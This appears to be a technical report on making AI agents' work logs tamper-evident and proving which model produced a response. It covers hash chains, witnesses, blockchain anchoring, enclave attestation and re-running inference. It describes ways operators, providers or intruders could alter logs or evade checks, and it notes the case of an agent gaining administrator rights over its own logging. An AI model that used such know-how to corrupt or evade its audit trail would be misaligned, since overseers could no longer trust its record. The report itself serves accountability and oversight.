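The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not reviewing supplier contracts, so the firm in the example probably does not have these duties now. It could acquire them if it used the same agent to screen job applicants.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places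 the same duty on the deployer, the organisation using the system. A firm that builds an agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

None of these articles prescribes a file format or a way to detect tampering. Six months may also be too short. If an agent misses a cancellation deadline in January, the firm may not notice until the next annual invoice arrives. Sharif recommends keeping logs of high-risk systems for at least 12 months, but even that could be too short for a longer contract.

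These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment took effect three days later, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Sharif's draft is unreliable here because the August revision still gives the old date and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

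An international standard for these logs, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along than the IETF drafts. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as "under publication", meaning it has reached the final production steps. The standard sets out requirements for logging events in AI systems and a model of the information to record. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the European version as a final draft. That version could matter more to companies in the EU, because once the EU lists a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a high-risk system that follows it meets the Act's requirements that the standard covers.

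## Making changes to the log detectable

A work log is by default an ordinary file, and anyone with permission to write to it can change an old entry without leaving a trace. Cryptography can make such changes detectable but cannot prevent them. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. The cryptographic techniques build on one another, and each detects an attack that the simpler ones do not.

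### Fingerprints

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice for logs, produces 32 bytes. Changing one digit of a payment produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint. If the firm emails Alice an entry's fingerprint and someone later edits the entry, she can compute the fingerprint again and see that it no longer matches. But if the firm keeps the fingerprint only in the same file as the entry, someone who edits the entry can replace the fingerprint too.

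Software has to write the same content as the same bytes every time, or an unchanged entry will raise a false alarm. JSON, a popular text format, allows the same fields in any order, so Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format with a fixed order.

A fingerprint also protects only the data that went into it. Stone's fingerprints omit inputs and outputs, which lets software shorten a long output without breaking the chain. But hashing the output after shortening it would have the same benefit and would also protect what remained.

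### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint together. Suppose the office agent's log for Tuesday has four entries. (These fingerprints are invented, and only four characters long.)

| No. | Entry | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened contract 17 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Accepted the supplier's new price | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
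| 3 | Sent the schedule to Alice | 9c07 | e5d2 |
| 4 | Opened contract 18 | e5d2 | 71b8 |

The firm later regrets the new price and wants to deny that the agent accepted it. If a manager just deletes entry 2, the chain breaks, because the next entry gives 9c07 as the previous fingerprint and no remaining entry has it. So the manager also renumbers the later entries and recomputes their fingerprints:

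| No. | Entry | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened contract 17 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Sent the schedule to Alice | 3fa1 | b640 |
| 3 | Opened contract 18 | b640 | 0d9e |

Anyone who receives only this file will find nothing wrong with it. At the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their recorder, a computer could rebuild a log of 10,000 entries in about half a second. Stone's draft nevertheless lists completeness among the things its chain proves, on the grounds that nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. That is true only if someone else has kept one of the old fingerprints.

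Suppose a witness outside the firm stored the number of entries, 4, and the latest fingerprint, 71b8, on Tuesday evening. The firm's new log has three entries, so at least one is missing. If the manager adds a harmless fourth entry, the count will be right but the fourth fingerprint will not be 71b8. By Friday the log may have 30 entries, and a checker who has the stored count will know to compare 71b8 with the fourth fingerprint instead of the latest.

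The witness never received the log entries, so it cannot identify or restore the one the manager removed. Any change the manager made to Tuesday's log before the witness received the fingerprint that evening would also have gone undetected.

### Signatures and stolen keys

The operator can sign the latest fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry, one signature covers the whole log. This reveals tampering by an outsider who recomputes the chain, or by an agent that gets access to the log file but not the key.

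A signature does not reveal tampering by the operator, who has the key and can sign the three-entry log as easily as the four-entry one. But if the supplier already has a signed copy of "4 entries, 71b8", the firm cannot plausibly claim that the supplier made it up.

An intruder who takes over the computer may steal the key and re-sign old entries. Schneier and Kelsey designed a way to prevent this. The logging machine shares a starting secret with a trusted machine elsewhere, and attaches to each entry a code computed from the current secret and the chain's latest fingerprint. It then hashes the secret to get the next one and destroys the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the secret for entry 501. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the intruder cannot forge codes for the first 500 entries. The intruder can still delete them, but the trusted machine will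 detect this the next time the two machines are in contact. The design does not protect against an operator who kept a copy of the starting secret.

Schneier and Kelsey accept that nothing can protect the entries a machine writes after an intruder takes it over, since the intruder can log anything with valid fingerprints and codes. An investigator therefore has to find out when the takeover happened. If the agent itself gains administrator rights on the computer that runs the harness, nothing can protect the entries written from then on either.

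### Proving that one entry is in the log

To let the supplier check one entry against a hash chain, the firm must also send at least a fingerprint of every later entry. For an early entry in a log of a million, those fingerprints would total about 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs, so the firm has to send far fewer of them.

For the four-entry log, software hashes the entries to get fingerprints A, B, C and D. It hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get a single fingerprint for the whole log, called the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the firm sends the supplier entry 2, A and CD. The supplier hashes entry 2 to get B, hashes A and B together to get AB, hashes AB and CD together, and compares the result with the root that the witness stored. If they match, the entry was in the log. The supplier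 never receives the text of the other three entries.

This is an inclusion proof. It needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level halves the number of fingerprints, so a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. A log of 100 entries needs seven levels, since 2⁶ is only 64 and 2⁷ is 128, so the proof is at most 7 hashes of 32 bytes, or 224 bytes. A log of a million entries needs 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof is at most 640 bytes.

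The tree also lets the operator prove that a log has only grown. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes this for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. In its example, a log has seven entries, and its root combines the fingerprint of the first four with the fingerprint of the last three. A witness that stored the root when the log had four entries already has the first fingerprint, so it needs only the second to compute the new root. If anyone had altered the first four entries, the result would not match the operator's new root.

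A consistency proof that starts from three entries instead of four takes four hashes, because the tree has since paired the third entry with the fourth. A proof needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels, so 672 bytes are enough for a log of a million entries. It exposes any rewriting between two roots without revealing any entries. But an operator can still keep two logs, add to each without changing earlier entries, and show them to different people.

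### The risk of copying the last leaf

Every round of pairing comes out even only if the number of fingerprints is a power of two. When it isn't, the recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues copies the last entry's fingerprint to fill the gap. It does this for the batches of 100 entries that they used in most of their tests.

Bitcoin's software did something similar, and Voight (2012), in *Full Disclosure*, explained how to exploit it. If the tree copies the last of three items, the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] have the same root. An attacker could take a valid block of transactions, repeat some of them and send the altered block to another computer. That computer would reject the block as invalid and record its hash. When the genuine block arrived with the same hash, the computer would ignore it and could get stuck there permanently. Bitcoin's developers fixed the flaw by rejecting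 blocks with duplicate transactions before storing them.

If the last item in an agent's log were a payment of 7,000 euros, a log that listed it once would have the same root as a log that listed it twice, so a checker could not tell from the root alone how many times the agent had paid. The recorder's entries carry sequence numbers, however, and a checker who compared them would notice that two entries had the same number.

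Certificate Transparency builds its tree without copying any entries. It splits them at the largest power of two below their total, so three entries become a pair and a single entry, and seven become four and three. The number of entries therefore determines the shape of the tree. Before hashing, the software puts one marker byte in front of every entry and a different one in front of every pair of fingerprints, which stops anyone from passing off a pair as an entry.

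### What a witness has to check

A witness that only records each new root with its date would not notice if the operator kept two versions of the log. Suppose the firm copies its log on Monday night and continues both copies. In one, the agent accepts the supplier's price on Tuesday, and in the other it doesn't. Both are correct extensions of Monday's log, so each would pass every test described so far.

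*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) sets out rules that deal with this while keeping the entries private. The operator regularly sends the witness a signed checkpoint containing the log's current entry count and root, along with those from the previous checkpoint. The witness must compare the previous values with the last checkpoint it accepted and verify the consistency proof. If the witness has already accepted Tuesday's first version, the second will fail this comparison. The witness must then refuse it and treat the failure as evidence that someone altered the log, never as an error to retry.

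The firm could send the second version to another witness. The supplier can guard against that by accepting only roots that several witnesses have signed. If it requires three out of five, any two groups of three share at least one witness, who would have to sign both versions for the supplier to accept both. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a signature means only that, at the given time, the longest consistent version of the log the witness had observed had this root. Another version may exist that the witness has not been shown.

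Mih also requires the operator to declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a missing checkpoint is noticeable. The interval also limits backdating. If checkpoints go out every hour, someone can invent an entry at 14:50 and date it 14:05, but cannot insert it the next day. Entries written since the last checkpoint have no more protection than those in an unwitnessed log.

The witness must be independent, and Mih calls a witness run by the operator a mere replica. Few ready-made services exist. In April 2026, Google was running witnesses for development and staging but still preparing its production service. In June, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* described a similar set of public witnesses, with the production one under construction. Brian Kuan, the developer of halo-record, told Help Net Security that he intends to fund his software through a hosted witness service.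 Operators would then pay their own witness, much as companies pay their auditors.

The other party to a deal may be a better choice to hold the log's fingerprints. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines keeping separate logs exchange their latest fingerprints and record each other's. If the office agent and the supplier's agent did this after every negotiation, neither company could rewrite its own log without contradicting the fingerprint in the other's, and the supplier would have a strong reason to keep its copy.

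According to Mih, witnessed checkpoints establish completeness only for entries that reached the log, and they cannot show that the firm has no second log under another name. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check that the log's operator is behaving correctly but forget to examine the entries.

### Publishing fingerprints on a blockchain

Instead of choosing a witness, an operator can anchor its log on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers copy and that no single company can rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues collect entries into batches, compute a Merkle root for each batch, and hash that root together with the value published for the previous batch:

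*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here *M*ₜ is the batch's Merkle root, *R*ₜ is the 32-byte value that goes on the blockchain, H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. The recorder also publishes a link to the previous value, but no part of any entry. If the operator removes a whole batch, the next batch's link will not match. If the operator publishes two values for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

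They tested the recorder mainly on artificial workloads of up to 10,000 actions, adding one layer of protection at a time. With every layer on, the median time to record an action was 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. The measurements show that 48 microseconds is the total time, although the abstract describes it as added time. Each entry took 512 bytes, up from 272, and most of the increase came from the structured fields rather than the cryptography. Closing a batch took longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to sign a transaction. These delays are negligible next to a tool call that reads a file or contacts a bank.

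Bindschaedler and colleagues checked the overhead on five sessions of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and found that full protection added about 14 microseconds per action. These sessions, which contained 38 actions in total, were the only real data.

To estimate the cost of anchoring, they made 100 transactions on a test network and applied assumed prices to the computation used. Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one action per second, a batch of 100 leaves the newest entries open to tampering for up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

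They then altered a log of 10,000 entries in four ways, making each type of change at ten positions, and recorded how often the software detected it. The software raised no false alarms.

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle tree added | With anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
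| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one position in ten because no entry follows the last one to reveal a change. The 90 per cent also assumes that the attacker didn't recompute the later fingerprints. An attacker who did, like the manager in the four-entry example, would have gone undetected at every position. An operator who holds the whole Merkle tree can rebuild that too. So only the last column is relevant to a dishonest operator, and only for batches already on the blockchain.

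The recorder's links can reveal a missing batch, but not an action missing from within a batch, and the design did not aim to ensure a complete log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that hardware attestation, a way of proving which software is running, could make the recorder harder to bypass.

They also list other limits. If the firm loses the stored entries, the published fingerprint proves that a log existed, but nobody can read the log. An operator can delay publication to gain time to rewrite entries, so somebody has to watch for gaps. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working, but its newest entries are unprotected until they can be published.

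### Who has to trust whom

Anchoring on a blockchain is one of several ways to keep evidence where the operator cannot alter it. These methods differ mainly in whom the supplier has to trust.

| Method | Whom the supplier has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever controls the storage, often the operator | The operator withholds the disc or produces a different one |
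| Timestamping service | The company that runs the service | The operator obtains timestamps for two versions and shows only one |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or enough independent witnesses | Without witnesses, different people may receive different versions |
| Public blockchain | The many computers that keep the blockchain running | The operator publishes late, or withholds the entries |

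A timestamping service signs a fingerprint of the data together with the time, which proves that the data existed by then. It does not compare one version of a log with the next. A transparency log is a public log from which anyone can demand proof that it includes an entry and that its later versions are consistent with earlier ones. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could show inconsistent versions to different users, who therefore have to trust the operator unless another mechanism, such as witnesses, compares the versions.

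Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. If two companies have agreed on an auditor in advance, they think a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on an intermediary. They reached these conclusions by reasoning and did not test the alternatives.

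A firm and its supplier already have a contract, and could name a witness in it by adding a clause. A blockchain makes more sense when agents from unconnected companies deal with each other only once. Even then, the two sides have to arrange how the supplier will know which blockchain account belongs to the firm's recorder, and who will keep the entries and hand them over on request.

### Showing some entries and hiding the rest

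A log that a firm uses to settle a dispute with one supplier will usually contain other suppliers' prices. Selective disclosure lets the firm reveal three entries out of a thousand and still prove that they come from the original log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every entry with its own key. The recorder uses a master secret to compute a key for each batch, then uses the batch key to compute a key for each entry. These calculations work in one direction only, so an auditor with three entry keys cannot compute a fourth. The auditor decrypts the three entries, checks that their fingerprints match those in the log, and uses inclusion proofs to connect them to the published value. But if a court orders the firm to hand over a batch key, the recipient can decrypt that whole batch.

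Schneier and Kelsey's older design computes the key for reading each entry partly from the entry's type, and the trusted machine decides which types a reader may see. A reader who asks for the key to a payment entry but claims the entry is a file access will receive a key that doesn't work. Readers can't use the keys to forge entries.

Selective disclosure also lets the firm mislead the supplier by choosing which entries to reveal. The firm could reveal the entry in which the supplier offered a discount and withhold the one in which the agent turned it down, even though both are in the log unaltered. The supplier should therefore ask for the types and sequence numbers of the surrounding entries, which the recorder stores unencrypted, and then request the keys to any that look relevant.

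### Erasing data from a permanent log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, in certain circumstances, to have their personal data erased. A supplier's sales manager whose name and phone number appear in the log might request this. But the chain is designed to expose deletions, so deleting the entry would break it.

The usual answer is to keep only a fingerprint of each entry in the permanent log and store the encrypted entry elsewhere. When a deletion request arrives, the firm destroys the key that decrypts the entry, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in old backups. The log still passes its checks because the fingerprint stays in it.

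In the recorder's design, deleting an entry key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can compute it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the firm has to destroy or replace the batch's key material. Since the batch key comes from the master secret, the firm would have to deal with that secret too, without losing access to everything else. An operator that expects deletion requests would do better to give each entry an independent random key and keep the keys in a list from which it can remove them individually.

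People can also destroy keys to get rid of evidence. The manager who wanted to hide the accepted price could destroy that entry's key and blame a privacy request, and no witness would raise an alarm. The log should therefore record each erasure, with the reason and who approved it. For entries likely to matter in a dispute, the other party can hold a copy of the key, but the firm then has to ask that party to delete its copy when an entry must be erased.

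Lawyers are less sure about the fingerprint that remains. Hashing a phone number does not hide it well, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value, known as a salt, before hashing prevents this, as long as the salt stays secret. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describes similar methods in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). For example, an organisation can put only a hash made with a secret key on the blockchain and keep the original data elsewhere. The Board strongly discourages storing personal data on the blockchain as plain text and prefers blockchains on which an authority controls who takes part.

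The EDPB (2025) wrote in a summary of its earlier draft that once an organisation deletes the original data, the proof alone cannot identify anyone. The final guidelines are more cautious, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026). In them, the EDPB treats even a salted or keyed hash as personal data. It also warns that destroying an encryption key works only until someone breaks the encryption, which is a concern for data that will stay public indefinitely. It is more favourable to a cryptographic commitment that hides its content perfectly. This resembles a salted hash, but once the original data and the secret value are gone, no amount of computing power can recover the content.

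These positions may be compatible. While the firm still has the sales manager's details and the salt, it can link the hash to her, so the hash is personal data. Once the firm deletes both, the link may be gone, and the final guidelines accept that an organisation can answer an erasure request by making the remaining data anonymous. But Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the guidelines for not explaining when hashing or encryption achieves this, particularly after a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the subject. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

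The guidelines are about blockchains, so they apply to a firm's own log mostly by analogy, but the GDPR covers both. A firm can reduce its exposure by keeping the fingerprints of individual entries in its own storage and giving outsiders only the root of each batch. The root of 100 salted entries is much harder to connect to one sales manager than a hash of her phone number is.

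## Showing which model and software produced the record

A witness can show that nobody has altered a log entry, but the model name in it may have been wrong from the start. The harness normally copies the name from the reply of the provider, the company that runs the model, and the firm can't see what produced that reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed: using a smaller model at busy times, storing the model's numbers less precisely (quantisation), cutting the context short, or returning an old answer to a similar question. The firm runs the harness, so it could also show the supplier different instructions from the ones it gave the agent.

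Such discrepancies do occur. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors found 17 such services, mentioned in 187 research papers, and nearly 46 per cent of the endpoints they tested failed an identity check. Discrepancies can also arise without dishonesty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its software from choosing the most likely words, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

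### A provider's signature

The simplest remedy is for the provider to sign what it sends. In Guan's design, the provider signs the fingerprints of the request and the response together, so the firm can't later change "reject the new price" to "accept" in its copy without detection. The provider sends long responses in pieces and links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the request's fingerprint.

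Companies often use a gateway to reach several model providers. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, point out that the gateway chooses the model and also writes the record used to explain and bill for that choice. They built a gateway that checks each choice against rules the customer has authorised and signs the result. In their tests, it added about 0.44 milliseconds to a request.

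Song objects that signed receipts come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This objection is decisive if Alice suspects the provider. But in a dispute over contract 17, the supplier suspects the firm, and the provider has no stake in the price, so its signature would be good evidence that the firm didn't invent the model's response. Guan is clear that the signature would not prove which weights (the model's internal numbers) the provider used, or that there was no hidden prompt.

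Signatures of this kind are still mostly proposals. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF in August, starts from the observation that responses today carry no verifiable statement of what produced them.

### Remote attestation

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

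The enclave can also prove to outsiders what it is running. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The supplier's computer sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave, producing a signed statement called a quote. The nonce stops the firm from reusing an old quote. The supplier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that nobody has revoked the signing key and that the measurement matches the software it expected. From then on, the enclave can sign each response with its private key, as 0G (2026) says its Sealed Inference service does.

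A measurement is a hash of the software, so it is of little use unless someone has examined that software. The software must also check the fingerprint of the weights, or an approved program could load a different model. The firm could run its harness in an enclave too and include the agent's instructions in the measurement. That would give the supplier evidence about the harness, which a provider's signature can't give.

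The loss of speed is small. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98 per cent of normal performance, and attestation usually happens only once, at start-up. Companies already sell such services, mainly to protect customers' data. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish the software that serves its models so that independent auditors can examine it. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Intel, rather than the hosting company, checks the evidence. The result is tied to the encrypted connection, so a customer can tell that the connection ends inside the attested machine.

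All this depends on the manufacturer's keys staying secret, and researchers have extracted some of them. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, they put a device between the processor and its memory and recovered keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. The device costs under $1,000 to build, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said the stolen keys also let an attacker run AI workloads with no protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. Intel and AMD issued advisories, but SC Media reports that neither intends to issue mitigations.

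A valid signature doesn't show whether the key has been stolen, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) also notes. These attacks need physical access, so the machine's owner is best placed to carry one out. The supplier should therefore be less reassured by a quote from a server in the firm's own basement than by one from a large cloud company with no interest in the dispute.

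### Running the computation again

A checker who has the model can give it the same text again and compare the answers. The checker supplies the logged tool results instead of calling the tools, because calling them again might pay invoice 2291 twice. The supplier can also test the harness if the firm kept the model's replies, the tool results and any clock times or random numbers the harness used. The supplier feeds these to the harness version named in the log and checks whether it produces the text the firm says it sent to the model.

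The harness is ordinary software and should give the same output when rerun on the same input, but models often don't. A model's output depends on billions of additions, and computers round after each one, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

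Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order of additions changes mainly because a server handles several customers' requests together, in a batch, and divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size, which varies with how busy the server is. People often blame parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but the same multiplication of the same data on one graphics processor (GPU) gives identical results every time. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, after which the texts diverge.

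Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the final answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

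#### Making the results identical

A kernel is a small program that does one operation on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). LMSYS also let users set the seed, the starting value for the random numbers, so that a checker can repeat answers that involve random choice.

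These modes don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those of SGLang and its rival vLLM. On a Llama model, most configurations gave matching results, but on a small Gemma model every configuration produced mismatches, for instance when the server split a long prompt differently. They also built their own engine and formally verified that scheduling and caching cannot change its results. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

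The slowdown from making output reproducible is shrinking. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix in advance the few settings that would otherwise vary with the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, while the engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The checker still needs the same software and type of GPU as the provider, because a different set-up may round differently.

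#### Allowing for small differences

If the provider's set-up is unknown or varied, the checker has to tolerate some rounding differences. *TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), compares numbers from inside the model instead of words. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. The checker then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. This takes a single pass, which is much faster than generating the text.

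Ong and colleagues accept a result if no more than 38 of the 128 values differ in magnitude and the remaining differences are small. Across several GPUs and software versions, at most 28 values differed in unaltered runs, compared with at least 67 when someone had secretly added an instruction to praise tacos. The method made no errors in their tests, which also covered swapped models and reduced precision. Recording took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used the method when strangers' computers helped train a model. Validators checked random samples and penalised invalid work.

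But a provider can write the text with a cheap model and then run it through the right one to get the correct values. Karvonen and colleagues note that this kind of check shows that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that 8-bit precision and slight changes to a prompt are also hard to detect. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds that small changes to earlier layers can alter an answer and still pass a check of the last layer alone.

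Karvonen and colleagues therefore check the choice of words. A model gives each possible token a score *s*, the software adds a random number *g* multiplied by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and the token with the highest total wins. A checker with the same seed has the same random numbers and can compute how far the provider's token *p* fell short of its own choice *v*:

δ = (*s*ᵥ + *T g*ᵥ) − (*s*ₚ + *T g*ₚ)

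The result is zero when the tokens agree, as over 98 per cent did in honest runs. Rounding occasionally produces a small gap, while a different model produces more and larger gaps. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, it could identify a model cut to 4-bit precision almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but it needed 1,000 to 5,000 for subtler changes. On one model, when honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs, the basic version could not reliably detect that the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0.

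This requires nothing extra from the provider, but the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, so it suits open models and providers testing their own service. Outsiders can only test closed models statistically. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that sends a few short questions and compares the spread of answers with the spread from a trusted copy of the service. A provider that recognises the test questions could route them to the genuine model, and even an honest result would be weak evidence about which model produced a particular response in the log.

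### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is like a fingerprint of the weights. It then writes the model's computation as a huge set of equations and produces a short proof that it has numbers satisfying them all. The checker tests the proof at random points, where a false claim would almost certainly fail. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many computers can work on different layers at once, and uses fingerprints to show that each layer's output was the next layer's input.

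A cryptographic proof of inference takes much longer to produce than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, an established system, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Producing a proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.36. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a model was trained, reports 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens.

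A more basic problem, according to Song, is that these systems usually prove a version of the model that works in whole numbers, while the provider serves one that rounds fractions. The outputs of the two versions diverge on long texts, so an honest provider may be unable to produce a proof. Song's alternative records the computation that ran and proves randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the work is bad, the chance that *k* samples all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ at one half and 105 samples, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have a chance of about 2⁻⁴¹ of escaping detection at least once.

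The same setting lets a provider skip just under half of the computation and always pass. Song replies that the usual ways of cheating, such as swapping the model, corrupt nearly all of the computation. Lowering the threshold to one tenth would require 691 samples instead of 105 for each type of check, and 6.6 times as much work. With a less strict setting, Song's software took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a tiny 0.6-billion-parameter model, and an ordinary processor checked the proof in about 10 milliseconds. At that rate, an agent session with 65 model calls would need about eight hours of proving.

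### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | What someone has to disclose | Whom the supplier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | Under a millisecond in one prototype | The request and response | The provider |
| Remote attestation | A few per cent of speed at best, and special hardware | The software, at least to an auditor | The chip's manufacturer and anyone who can get at the machine |
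| Running it again | One fast pass per response checked; more if the results must be identical | Weights, full prompt and usually the seed | Whoever does the checking, if not the supplier |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes of computing per response | A commitment to the weights | Whoever says which model the commitment belongs to |

A firm that runs an open model can get strong evidence cheaply by saving the prompts and seeds and letting an agreed auditor re-run a random sample. For a closed model, a provider's signature is enough if only the firm's honesty is in doubt. If the provider's honesty is also in doubt, attestation is the practical choice in 2026, preferably on a machine that neither side controls. Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust but are still too slow for routine agent work.

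All four methods identify a computation, but they don't show that its output was true or that acting on it was wise. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another draft standard for signed responses, expressly makes no claim that a decision was correct, safe or lawful. Song also excludes the truth of what tools return. If the agent misread the 90-day notice period in contract 17 as 30 days, the provider could sign that answer, the enclave could attest to it, a second run could repeat it and a proof could confirm it, and the firm would still miss the deadline.

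## Recording what the agent remembers

In January, Alice adds an exception to her rule so that the agent can pay the office rent of 6,200 euros every month without her approval. In March she falls out with the landlord and withdraws the exception. If the agent still pays the rent in April without asking, the work log will show that it did so, but not why. The reason may be that the memory store still contains the exception. To find out, somebody has to trace the rule from Alice's messages to the text that the model received in April.

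### The path of a stored rule

The agent or separate memory software writes the entry from Alice's message or from a summary of the session, and may later merge it with other entries. The rule can change or disappear at any of these steps.

| Step | What can happen to Alice's rule | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | A forwarded email that quotes the rule looks like an instruction from Alice | Full text, time, and the sender according to the login |
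| A model summarises the session | The exception or its withdrawal drops out | The user's limits before and after, and where to find the full text |
| Software writes an entry | "Ben thinks the rent is exempt" becomes "the rent is exempt" | The exact entry, its source message, its author, the time, and what the source had authority to permit |
| Software merges entries | The withdrawal disappears into the older rule | The previous versions, and which entry replaced which |
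| The harness searches the store | The search returns the exception but not the withdrawal | The query, the entries returned and their order, and the session |
| The entry goes into the model's input | Its date and status stay behind in the database | The exact text that the model received |
| The model acts | It follows the entry or ignores it | A link from the action to the entries in the input |

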